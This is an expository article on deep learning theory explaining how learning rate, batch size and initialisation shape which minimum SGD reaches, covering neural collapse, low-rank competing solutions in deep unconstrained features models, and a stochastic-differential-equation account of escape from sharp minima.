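# How learning rate, batch size and initialisation affect which minimum stochastic gradient descent reaches, and whether that minimum is neurally collapsed

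## Background: many minima, three training settings and two meanings of collapse

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It starts from random weights and, at each step, adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a small random sample of the training data. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings of them fit the training data equally well. Three choices made before training (the learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the random starting weights) influence which of those settings SGD reaches, but researchers disagree about how. One good place to look for an answer is the last few layers of a trained image classifier, whose internal geometry often settles into a very regular pattern, called neural collapse, and sometimes into something else.

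### Why so many weights fit the same data

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. In a neural network the input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers before the last turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $h(x)$. The last layer computes one score per class, $Wh(x)+b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix with a row for each class and $b$ is a vector of constants called biases. The network returns the class with the highest score.

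The training loss measures how wrong those scores are, averaged over the training examples. With the squared-error loss, the target score is one for the right class and zero for the others, and a network that hits every target has a loss of exactly zero. The cross-entropy loss, which is more common in practice, approaches zero without reaching it, because it keeps falling as the right class's score rises further above the others, even after the network labels every training example correctly.

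A training problem is overparameterised when the network has more parameters than the data can determine. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual condition as $D > qN$, where $D$ is the number of parameters, $q$ the number of outputs and $N$ the number of examples. Fitting all $N$ examples exactly means satisfying $qN$ equations, and when there are more unknowns than equations, the solutions usually form continuous families.

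In practice, a network can have far more parameters than equations to satisfy. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Fitting them exactly means solving 500,000 equations, one for each image and class. If these are independent, the exact fits form a surface with more than 1.1 million dimensions. Trained without weight decay or data augmentation, the network labelled every training image correctly and about 86% of new ones. They then replaced every training label with a random one. The network still reached 100% on the training set, but scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would achieve. Since a network of this size can fit even random labels, we can infer very little from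 a low training loss about which function it computes. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this result as the puzzle to explain.

Something other than the loss must therefore determine which solution training reaches. This is called implicit bias, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as a preference over solutions that comes from the algorithm, the initialisation, the parameterisation and the training path. In the simplest proven case, linear regression with more unknowns than examples, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

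Such proofs are harder to find for networks with nonlinear layers. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a two-layer network that learns a linear function. With two hidden neurons, the exact fit is unique up to relabelling the neurons and rescaling their weights, and the neurons point in opposite directions along the line that defines the target. With four or more, infinitely many other arrangements also fit exactly, and SGD started at any of them would never move. But if the starting weights and learning rate are small enough, the path SGD takes brings every neuron close to one of the same two directions.

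### The update rule and its settings

Write $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $\ell_i$ for the loss on training example $i$. One step of SGD is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of examples drawn at random for step $t$, and the batch size $B$ is the number of examples in it. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ points in the direction in which the loss on example $i$ rises fastest, so the update subtracts it. The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the averaged gradient and so controls how far the parameters move. When each batch contains the whole training set, the method is full-batch gradient descent and no randomness remains after initialisation. With smaller batches, the minibatch gradient differs from the full-batch gradient by a random amount called the gradient noise, which grows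 as $B$ shrinks.

The initialisation scale is the typical size of the random weights at the start of training. Weight decay, a further setting, adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, and the optimal solution becomes the one with the lowest sum of the two. Of two solutions that fit equally well, the one with smaller weights is then better. Unlike implicit bias, this preference is explicit in the objective.

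Engineers rarely hold the learning rate fixed during training. They typically follow a learning-rate schedule that starts high and lowers the rate later. One common recipe trains for 350 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and divides the learning rate by ten a third of the way through and again at two thirds. "The learning rate" of a run usually means its initial value.

### Sharpness and rank

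A network with just two weights shows what sharpness is. Let its output be $w_1 w_2 x$, and train it with squared error on a single example, $x = 1$ with target 1. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, which is zero at $(1, 1)$, at $(2, \frac{1}{2})$, at $(10, \frac{1}{10})$ and everywhere else on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss curves around a point. On that curve it equals

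$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues, the amounts of curvature along its two principal directions, are $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and $0$. The zero belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. The larger eigenvalue is the sharpness. It is 2 at $(1,1)$, 4.25 at $(2, \frac{1}{2})$ and about 100 at $(10, \frac{1}{10})$. All three points have the same loss and compute the same function, but the first is a flat minimum by comparison with the last.

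The toy network also shows how the starting point affects which minimum training reaches. When the learning rate is very small, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant throughout training, so a run that starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$ ends at $(1,1)$, while one that starts at about $(1.94, 0)$ ends at $(2, \frac{1}{2})$. Given time, weight decay would bring both runs close to $(1,1)$, the minimum with the smallest sum of squared weights. The example can't show the effect of batch size, because training on a single example produces no gradient noise.

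Rank describes matrices, and here the matrices of interest hold feature vectors. A 2-by-2 matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and its two singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand matrix has singular values 1 and 1, so its rank is two. The right-hand matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is one, and it flattens the circle to a line segment. If each column is the average feature vector of one class, the two classes on the left point in perpendicular directions, while those on the right point in opposite directions along one line. Low rank means that the class averages span fewer dimensions, but a classifier can still separate the classes perfectly.

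Singular values in trained networks are often tiny but not exactly zero. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 strictly has rank two, though the second value hardly matters. Effective rank is a smooth count of the singular values that matter, and for this matrix it is close to one.

### Neural collapse, shallow and deep

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets and continued training long after the networks had stopped making training errors. Just before the last layer, the features of training images from the same class had become almost identical to the class average (NC1). The class averages, measured from the overall average, had become nearly equal in length, and the angles between them were nearly equal and as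 wide as possible (NC2). The rows of $W$ had aligned with the class averages (NC3). As a result, the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest average (NC4).

For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages tends to $-1/(K-1)$. With three classes, such as cats, dogs and ships, this is $-\frac{1}{2}$, an angle of 120 degrees, and the class averages approach the corners of an equilateral triangle. Early in training the features of the three classes form loose, overlapping clouds. By the end, the features of all the cats in the training set are at nearly the same point, one corner of the triangle, with the dogs at the second corner and the ships at the third. The three rows of $W$ run along the lines from the triangle's centre to its corners. The triangle occupies only two dimensions, even if the feature space has hundreds. In general the pattern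 fills $K-1$ dimensions, with $K-1$ equal singular values.

None of this is necessary for labelling the training set correctly, since wide clouds would also work if they did not overlap. Papyan and colleagues describe the collapsed classifiers as a "very tiny subset" of those one could have expected. Their evidence covers many networks and datasets but a narrower range of training settings. They fully trained 480 models, trying 25 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.25 for most pairs of network and dataset, and kept the model with the lowest test error for each pair. They fixed batch size and weight decay for each dataset. The published curves therefore show collapse at well-tuned learning rates, but not what happens at the others.

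Later work found similar structure in earlier layers of the network. Deep neural collapse (DNC) is collapse in several of the final layers. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) defines it layer by layer. Let $M_l$ be the matrix whose columns are the class averages at layer $l$.

- DNC1: all training examples of a class have the same feature vector at that layer.
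- DNC2: the class averages are perpendicular to one another and equal in length, so that $M_l^\top M_l$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.
- DNC3: every row of the layer's weight matrix is either zero or parallel to one of the class averages.

The angles are 90 degrees instead of 120 because the layers in this definition have no biases and the overall average is not subtracted. Three perpendicular arrows of equal length, like the edges that meet at the corner of a cube, have tips that form an equilateral triangle. Subtracting their average moves the triangle's centre to the origin, which makes the angles 120 degrees again. Without this centring, the class averages span $K$ dimensions instead of $K-1$. A low-rank solution also fits the data, but its class averages span fewer than $K$ dimensions.

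"Collapse" has a second meaning in this literature. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "stochastic collapse" for the way gradient noise draws SGD to states in which neurons vanish or become identical. Neural collapse concerns the arrangement of features by class, and it can appear in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise.

### The unconstrained features model

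Proving anything about the features of a real network is difficult because they depend on the data and on every earlier layer. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, reasoned that a heavily overparameterised network can give almost any feature vector to any training example. They therefore dropped the earlier layers and treated the features as free variables, which gradient descent adjusts together with $W$ and $b$. This is the unconstrained features model (UFM), which some authors call the layer-peeled model (reviewed in Kothapalli, 2022, *Neural Collapse*).

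This simplified model has features only for the training examples, so it cannot make predictions about new images, but it does reproduce collapse. Mixon and colleagues studied a version without weight decay, in which the collapsed solution is just one of many with zero loss. They ran gradient descent from random initialisations of different scales, with three classes, three examples of each and fifteen-dimensional features. The smaller the initialisation, the closer the end state came to neural collapse.

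Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, extended the idea to several layers. In the deep UFM the free features $H_1$ pass through $L$ weight matrices with a ReLU, written $\sigma$, between them, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\|P-Y\|_F^2+\frac{1}{2}\Big(\lambda_1\|W_1\|_F^2+\cdots+\lambda_L\|W_L\|_F^2+\lambda_0\|H_1\|_F^2\Big), \qquad P = W_L\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1H_1)).$$

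Here $P$ is the matrix of model outputs, $Y$ is the matrix of target labels, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the squared-error loss, and the others are weight decay on each layer and on the features, with strengths $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_L$. For two classes and any number of layers, every optimal solution shows DNC, unless the penalties are so strong that setting all weights and features to zero is best.

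Súkeník and colleagues tested whether real networks can behave like free variables. They trained a small deep UFM until it had collapsed, froze its weight matrices, attached them to a ResNet-20 with random weights, and trained only the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Attaching the untrained network destroyed the collapse, but training restored it, so the ResNet had learned the features that the frozen layers required. This is decent support for the assumption in one architecture on one dataset, but weaker evidence that ordinary training, which updates every layer at once, will reach such features. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning, similarly notes that the UFM links an objective to its best geometry but leaves out how a finite network learns its features. It also describes newer proofs that do not assume free features. One shows that the optimal solutions of certain ResNets and transformers with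 weight penalties are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth.

In the deep UFM with more than two classes, some lower-rank solutions achieve a lower penalised loss than DNC once there are enough classes and layers. Súkeník and colleagues therefore concluded in 2024 that when training reaches DNC in such cases, the cause is an implicit bias of the optimisation procedure.

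The value of the loss doesn't show which of the available minima training reaches, or which setting determines this. One possible explanation is gradient noise, whose strength depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Another is that the learning rate limits how sharp a minimum can be before SGD fails to settle there. A third is that the shape of the loss landscape matters most, together with the network's width and initialisation.

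## Neural collapse and the lower-rank solutions that compete with it

In the unconstrained features model with a single weight matrix after the free features, neural collapse is the best solution under weight decay. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, which gradient descent can leave by moving downhill. This changes when several layers follow the features, because weight decay acts differently on a chain of layers.

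### How weight decay becomes a penalty on rank

Suppose $m$ weights must multiply to a number $s$, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. The penalty is smallest when every weight equals $s^{1/m}$, which gives $m\,s^{2/m}$. Making the product 100 times as large multiplies this minimum penalty by 100 with two weights, by 10 with four, and by only about 1.6 with twenty. With many weights, the minimum penalty depends mostly on whether the product is zero and very little on how large it is.

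Matrices behave in the same way, one singular value at a time. If a matrix $X$ with singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is the product of $m$ matrices, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is

$$\min_{A_m\cdots A_1 = X}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\|A_j\|_F^2 \;=\; m\sum_i s_i^{2/m}.$$

The sum on the right is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm of $X$. For singular values 1 and 0.01, it equals 1.01 with two factors and 1.63 with twenty. As the number of factors grows, the sum approaches the rank of $X$, which is 2 in this example. Weight decay on each layer of a deep stack therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the rank of the whole product.

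In the deep unconstrained features model, the features and weight matrices form such a chain, except for the ReLUs between them. A ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the argument carries over to solutions whose intermediate features are all non-negative. Súkeník and colleagues used this argument as an intuition for why DNC, which uses $K$ dimensions at every layer, might not be optimal.

### Ten classes in five dimensions

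There is an obstacle to using fewer dimensions. With squared-error loss, the targets for $K$ classes are $K$ perpendicular vectors, so a network that fits them must produce outputs of rank $K$. In a purely linear network, every layer would then need rank $K$ as well. A ReLU removes this constraint because it can raise the rank of a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

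The matrix on the left has rank one and the matrix on the right has rank two. A network can therefore represent its classes in a few dimensions through most layers and recover the missing dimensions at the last ReLU.

Súkeník and colleagues built an explicit solution of this kind. For ten classes, it uses five points and the ten lines that join them in pairs, with one line per class. In the middle layers, a class's feature vector has one entry per point (up to rescaling and repeated neurons), so the ten classes fit in five dimensions. Only the entries for the two endpoints of the class's line are non-zero. The class for the line between points 1 and 2 has features $(1,1,0,0,0)$, and the class for points 4 and 5 has $(0,0,0,1,1)$. The feature vectors of two classes are 60 degrees apart if their lines share an endpoint and perpendicular otherwise. No entry is negative, so the ReLUs in these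 layers leave the features unchanged.

The layer just before the last ReLU has one neuron for each of the ten lines. Each neuron sums the five entries with weight $-1$ for the two points on its own line and $+1$ for the other three. Its value is $-2$ for its own class, $0$ for classes that share one point with it, and $2$ for classes that share none. The 10-by-10 matrix of these values has rank five. The ReLU replaces every $-2$ with zero, which raises the rank to ten, so the final weight matrix can send the ten classes to ten separate targets.

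This is the strongly regular graph (SRG) solution, named after the pattern of shared points. Since $r$ points provide $r(r-1)/2$ lines, the rank in the middle layers grows only like the square root of the number of classes, $K$. The SRG solution needs 10 dimensions for 45 classes, where DNC needs 45, and 46 dimensions for 1,000 classes, where DNC needs 1,000. When $K$ is not exactly $r(r-1)/2$, one can drop the surplus classes from a larger SRG solution, or combine a smaller one with a small DNC solution for the remaining classes.

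Súkeník and colleagues proved that the SRG solution has a lower loss than DNC when there are at least four layers and at least six classes, or exactly three layers and at least ten classes. The result requires every layer to be at least $K$ neurons wide and every matrix to have some weight decay, but not so much that zero weights are best. They prove it by writing each loss as a function of a single overall scale and comparing the two functions. By their formulas, with ten classes and equal fit, the SRG penalty is at most 88% of the DNC penalty with four layers and at most 63% with ten layers.

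The advantage also grows with the number of classes. If the DNC loss stays below 0.499 (zero weights give a loss of 0.5), then

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SRG}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DNC}}} = \mathcal{O}\!\left(K^{-\frac{L-3}{2(L+1)}}\right).$$

The exponent is $-\frac{1}{10}$ at four layers and approaches $-\frac{1}{2}$ as depth increases. At three layers it is zero, so the formula does not imply a growing advantage, although the computed gap is still large when there are many classes.

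The SRG solution is not necessarily the best one, since the proof only shows that it beats DNC. Numerical searches found solutions better than DNC over a wider range, starting at three classes with four or more layers and at seven classes with three layers. DNC is optimal with only two classes or only two layers. Gradient descent sometimes finds the SRG solution. It appeared in some runs of the model itself and in a ResNet-20 with a five-layer head trained on MNIST with ordinary weight decay.

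### The part of collapse that stays optimal

The SRG solution lacks the perpendicular class averages of DNC2 but still satisfies DNC1, meaning that all training examples of a class have identical features. Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution of the deep model satisfies DNC1 in the last layer, for any number of classes and layers.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal solution gave two examples of the same class different features, $x$ and $y$, just before the last weight matrix. Because the loss is a sum over examples, the same weights would then give two optimal solutions to a smaller problem with one example per class, differing only in whether they use $x$ or $y$. The gradient for the last weight matrix must be zero in both. That gradient is the sum of a weight-decay term, which is the same in both, and a term that multiplies each example's error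 by its features. It follows that $a x^\top = b y^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are the errors on the examples with features $x$ and $y$. Apart from some degenerate cases that the proof handles separately, this forces $x$ and $y$ to be parallel, and a separate calculation shows that two different optimal features cannot be parallel.

For earlier layers the result is approximate. It applies to a version of the model that replaces the sharp corner of the ReLU with a small smooth curve, and the possible spread within a class shrinks to zero as that curve does. It is not known whether DNC1 is strictly optimal at every layer, but every solution that Súkeník and colleagues reached in experiments had it. DNC and its alternatives therefore differ mainly in how they arrange the class averages.

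### Pairing the classes under cross-entropy

Cross-entropy does not require $K$ perpendicular outputs, only a right-class score well above the others, so the final scores (the logits) can themselves have low rank. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, studied this case in a deep unconstrained features model without ReLUs. They proved that, wherever the gradient vanishes, all the matrices in the chain share the same singular values and adjacent matrices line up. The loss at such a point depends only on the logit matrix $Z$ and its singular values $s_i$:

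$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = g(Z) + \frac{\lambda (L+1)}{2}\sum_i s_i^{\frac{2}{L+1}}.$$

Here $g$ is the average cross-entropy loss, and there are $L+1$ factors because the features count as one.

Four classes are enough to see the competition. Take one example per class and let each column hold the four scores of one example. Under DNC, and under an alternative that arranges the classes in pairs, the logits are

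$$Z_{\text{DNC}} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_{\text{paired}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score. Under DNC every margin is 1. In the paired solution the margin is 2 against the class's partner and 1 against the other two classes, so its smallest margin is also 1. DNC has three singular values of 1, and the paired solution has two singular values of 2.

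With three layers the exponent is $\frac{2}{4}$, and the sums of powers are $3$ for DNC and $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ for the low-rank paired solution, which therefore has the lower penalty. With two layers the exponent is $\frac{2}{3}$, and the sums are $3$ and $2 \times 2^{2/3} \approx 3.17$, so DNC has the lower penalty. This difference decides the comparison when weight decay is weak. The paired solution always has slightly lower cross-entropy because the margin between partners is larger. For example, if we multiply both matrices by 5, the cross-entropy is about 0.020 for DNC and 0.013 for the paired solution.

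For any even number of classes $K$, the sums are $K-1$ for DNC and $\frac{K}{2}\,2^{2/(L+1)}$ for the paired solution. With one layer, the paired solution's sum is $K$, which is always larger than $K-1$. This is consistent with neural collapse being optimal in the single-layer model. With ten classes and three layers, the sums are $9$ for DNC and $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$ for the paired solution, a much wider gap than with four classes.

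When the paired solution has both a lower penalty and a lower cross-entropy than DNC at the same scale, it also has a lower loss than DNC at DNC's best scale. This gives Garrod and Keating's first theorem, that no DNC solution is a global minimum with at least three layers and four classes, or with two layers and at least six classes. The result disagrees with a 2023 theorem by Dang and colleagues that collapse is optimal in nearly the same model. Garrod and Keating traced the problem to a bound that lets the singular values vary freely, although a collapsed solution must have $K-1$ equal ones. At the paired solution, the bound is lower than any value a collapsed solution can reach.

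Their second theorem applies to any structure, including DNC. If a matrix of lower rank also gives each training example its highest score in the right class, then beyond some depth it can achieve a lower loss, unless weight decay is so strong that zero is best for both. A rank-two matrix can classify every example correctly, however many classes there are. One such matrix gives each class a different point on a circle, and the score of class $c'$ on an example of class $c$ is the dot product of their two vectors. Each vector has its largest dot product with itself, so every example gets the right label.

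The circle is inefficient in a shallow model because neighbouring classes are close together, so the logits must be very large to separate them. The table gives the sum $\sum_i s_i^{2/(L+1)}$ for ten classes, with each solution scaled so that its smallest margin is 1.

| Layers $L$ | DNC (rank 9) | Paired classes (rank 5) | Evenly spaced on a circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
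| 2 | 9 | 7.94 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.07 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.30 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.67 | 3.62 |

The paired solution overtakes DNC at two layers, and by five layers the circle has overtaken both. Other arrangements, such as those of rank three or four, may do better still at some depths.

The third theorem describes the optimum as the depth $L$ increases. If weight decay falls faster than $1/L$, the optimum eventually labels every training example correctly, and, after rescaling, all but at most two of its singular values are zero or shrink at least exponentially with depth. If weight decay falls more slowly than $1/L$, the penalty outweighs the fitting loss and all the logits shrink to zero. With 100 classes, weak weight decay and a deep enough stack, the optimum is therefore close to rank two, while DNC has rank 99.

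Garrod and Keating also proved that DNC is not optimal in a version of the model with ReLUs, for at least ten classes with five or more layers, or more than 16 classes with four. They assumed that a ReLU does not shrink the overall average of the features relative to the differences between classes. This held in their experiments, but they did not prove it.

### Depth without weight decay

The penalty on rank came from weight decay, which the model applies directly to the features. Engineers instead apply weight decay to the weights of the whole network, so the penalty may not be relevant to real training. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) therefore removed weight decay altogether and found that depth alone still makes DNC suboptimal.

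Without weight decay, the weights keep growing because cross-entropy never reaches zero, so what matters is the direction they grow in. Garrod and colleagues analysed this case under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. Lyu and Li had already shown that, once the loss is small enough, the weights can only settle into directions that are stationary points of another problem. That problem is to minimise the total squared size of the weights while keeping every margin at least 1. For a given logit matrix, the smallest total is again $(L+1)\sum_i s_i^{2/(L+1)}$, so the thresholds and the sums in the worked examples and the table also apply here. DNC is not the best solution with two layers and at least six classes, or with at least three layers and at least four classes.

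There is a more direct way to see the effect of depth. Scale every matrix in the chain so that its squared entries add up to 1. Under DNC each matrix spreads this total equally over $K-1$ singular values, so each singular value is $1/\sqrt{K-1}$. Multiplying $L+1$ such matrices raises the singular values to the power $L+1$, and the norm of the resulting logit matrix is $(K-1)^{-L/2}$. A solution with $r$ equal singular values has larger ones, because it spreads the same total over fewer directions, and its logit norm is $r^{-L/2}$. The ratio is

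$$\frac{\|Z_{\text{DNC}}\|_F}{\|Z_{\text{low rank}}\|_F} = \left(\frac{K-1}{r}\right)^{-L/2}.$$

For ten classes, three layers and rank two, the ratio is $4.5^{-1.5} \approx 0.105$, so with weights of the same total size, DNC produces logits about a tenth as large as the rank-two solution does. Garrod and colleagues describe this as low-rank matrices propagating norm more efficiently.

Larger logits do not always mean larger margins. In the same example, the circle's logits are ten times as large as those of DNC, but its smallest margin is lower, at 0.0095 against 0.0123, because its classes are close together. The paired solution's logits exceed those of DNC by less, but it separates its classes better than the circle does, and its smallest margin is 0.020. The best structure at a given depth balances logit size against class separation.

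An example with four classes and three layers shows the trade-off. Each class is represented by a vector, and the dot products of the vectors are the logits. DNC places the four vectors about 109 degrees apart on a sphere of radius 0.29, so the distance between any two is 0.47. The paired solution, which has lower rank, places them at the corners of a square on a circle of radius 0.35. Neighbouring vectors are then only 90 degrees apart, but the distance between them is 0.50. The paired solution has smaller angles between neighbours but a larger radius, and the radius matters more for the training loss.

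These arrangements were already known as softmax codes, the best arrangements available when the feature space has fewer than $K-1$ dimensions and neural collapse does not fit. In two dimensions a softmax code is a regular polygon. Garrod and colleagues proved that, as the number of layers goes to infinity, the best solution is this polygon, even when the network is wide enough for neural collapse. The proof covers only solutions in which the examples of a class share the same logits, the logits are dot products of class vectors and those vectors have equal length. For ordinary depths the evidence is experimental. Four-layer models that had trained to rank $r$ reached nearly the same normalised margins as single-layer models with a width of only $r$.

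These results concern plain stacks of layers. In a ResNet or a transformer, where skip connections add each layer's input to its output, the collapsed solution can be the better one. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the best solutions there are nearly collapsed. A likely reason is that a layer with a skip connection can pass its features on unchanged with weights of zero, so keeping $K-1$ directions through many layers adds almost nothing to the weight penalty. Garrod and colleagues point out that most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues first observed neural collapse had skip connections, and that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse. The low-rank alternatives matter most for networks that end in several plain fully connected layers.

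### Why training can still end in neural collapse

Even when lower-rank solutions are better, gradient descent does not always find them, because DNC remains a local optimum. In the four-class example with three layers, the path $(1-t)\,Z_{\text{DNC}} + t\,Z_{\text{paired}}$ leads from the DNC matrix at $t = 0$ to the paired one at $t = 1$. Every margin stays at 1 or above along the way. Two of the singular values grow from 1 to 2 as $1+t$, and the third shrinks from 1 to 0 as $1-t$. The sum of their square roots starts at 3, rises to about 3.16 at $t = 0.6$ and only then falls to 2.83. A procedure that moves downhill in small steps from a point near DNC would never cross that rise.

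The hump arises because the square root is steep near zero and flatter further out. As a direction is removed, most of its penalty disappears only at the very end, while the penalty on the other two directions rises from the start. Garrod and colleagues proved that any small change away from DNC, not just one along this path, raises the total size of the weights if it keeps all the margins at 1 or above. With two or more layers and enough classes, the problem therefore has several local optima, whereas neural collapse is the only one in the single-layer model.

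With weight decay, the guarantee is slightly weaker. Garrod and Keating showed that, when weight decay is weak enough, there are deep neural collapse (DNC) solutions where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction. These solutions are either local minima or flat saddles, and gradient descent has trouble leaving either.

Which solution a run reaches therefore depends on its initialisation and the path it takes during training, and wide networks in particular tend to start out in the direction of collapse. The theorems do not cover the learning rate or the batch size. Garrod and Keating list both among the factors that may affect which solution training reaches, and leave them for future work.

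## The view that minibatch noise selects the minimum

When batches are smaller than the training set, SGD follows the slope of the training loss only approximately. On the noise view, these errors help determine where training ends by pushing the weights out of some solutions and into others. The strength of the push depends on the learning rate η and the batch size B only through their ratio η/B, the noise scale. Most of the theory below uses tools from physics, where researchers have long studied how random kicks move a particle around a landscape.

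### From SGD to a differential equation

Each SGD step splits into the full-batch gradient and the gradient noise:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k) - \eta\,\varepsilon_k .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\varepsilon_k$ is the gradient noise. If SGD draws its examples independently, $\varepsilon_k$ has mean zero and covariance $C(\theta)/B$. The matrix $C(\theta)$ is the covariance of the single-example gradients, and averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides it by $B$.

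Now measure time as $t = \eta k$, so that each step lasts $\eta$ units. In time $t$, SGD takes $t/\eta$ steps, and each one adds noise with covariance $\eta^2 C/B$. The total is

$$\frac{t}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,C = t\cdot\frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

A continuous process with the same average movement and the same accumulated noise obeys the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

$$d\theta = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{B}}\;C(\theta)^{1/2}\,d\xi_t ,$$

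where $\xi_t$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. The learning rate and batch size appear only as η/B. A run with η = 0.1 and B = 100 therefore has the same equation as a run with η = 0.2 and B = 200, which covers the same time in half as many steps.

The SDE approximation of SGD assumes independent draws, whereas most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. It also assumes that the noise is roughly Gaussian. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, checked the Gaussian assumption in a three-layer network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and found a close match for batch sizes above 16.

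The learning rate must also be small for the SDE to approximate SGD. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, while the continuous equation multiplies it by $e^{-\eta h}$ over the same time. For $\eta h = 0.1$ the two factors are 0.90 and 0.905. For $\eta h = 1.9$ they are −0.9 and 0.15, so gradient descent lands on the far side of the minimum, almost as far away as before, while the continuous path approaches it without crossing. Above $\eta h = 2$ gradient descent diverges, but the continuous path still converges. The SDE therefore leaves out any effect of the learning rate that comes from the length of the steps.

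### Escape from sharp minima

Suppose a ridge separates two valleys of the loss, and the lowest point on the ridge is a saddle. Full-batch gradient descent would stay in whichever valley it entered first, but minibatch noise eventually carries the weights over the ridge. Xie and colleagues calculated the average time this takes.

The argument relies on a link between noise and curvature. Near a minimum the full-batch gradient is almost zero, so the noise covariance is roughly the average of each example's gradient multiplied by its own transpose, divided by the batch size $B$. Under statistical theory this average approximates the Hessian $H$, so the noise covariance is about $H/B$. The noise is therefore largest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the entries of the noise covariance and the Hessian had a correlation of up to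 0.999.

The average escape time is then

$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{h_b}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta\mathcal{L}}{\eta}\left(\frac{\alpha}{h_a}+\frac{1-\alpha}{h_b}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ is the height of the ridge above the minimum, $h_a$ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction, and $h_b$ is the size of the downward curvature at the saddle. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path.

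For a ridge of height 0.02, with η = 0.1, B = 100, $\alpha = \frac12$ and $h_b = 10$, the exponent is 4 for a sharp minimum with $h_a = 10$ and 12 for a flatter one with $h_a = 2$. Escape from the flatter minimum therefore takes $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as long. Doubling the batch size doubles both exponents, which multiplies the escape time by about 55 for the sharp minimum and about 163,000 for the flatter one.

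The exponential dependence on curvature comes from the gradient noise varying in strength with direction and position. If the noise were uniform, curvature would appear only in the factor in front of the exponential. In one dimension, the weights would then stay only about 2.2 times as long in a minimum five times flatter.

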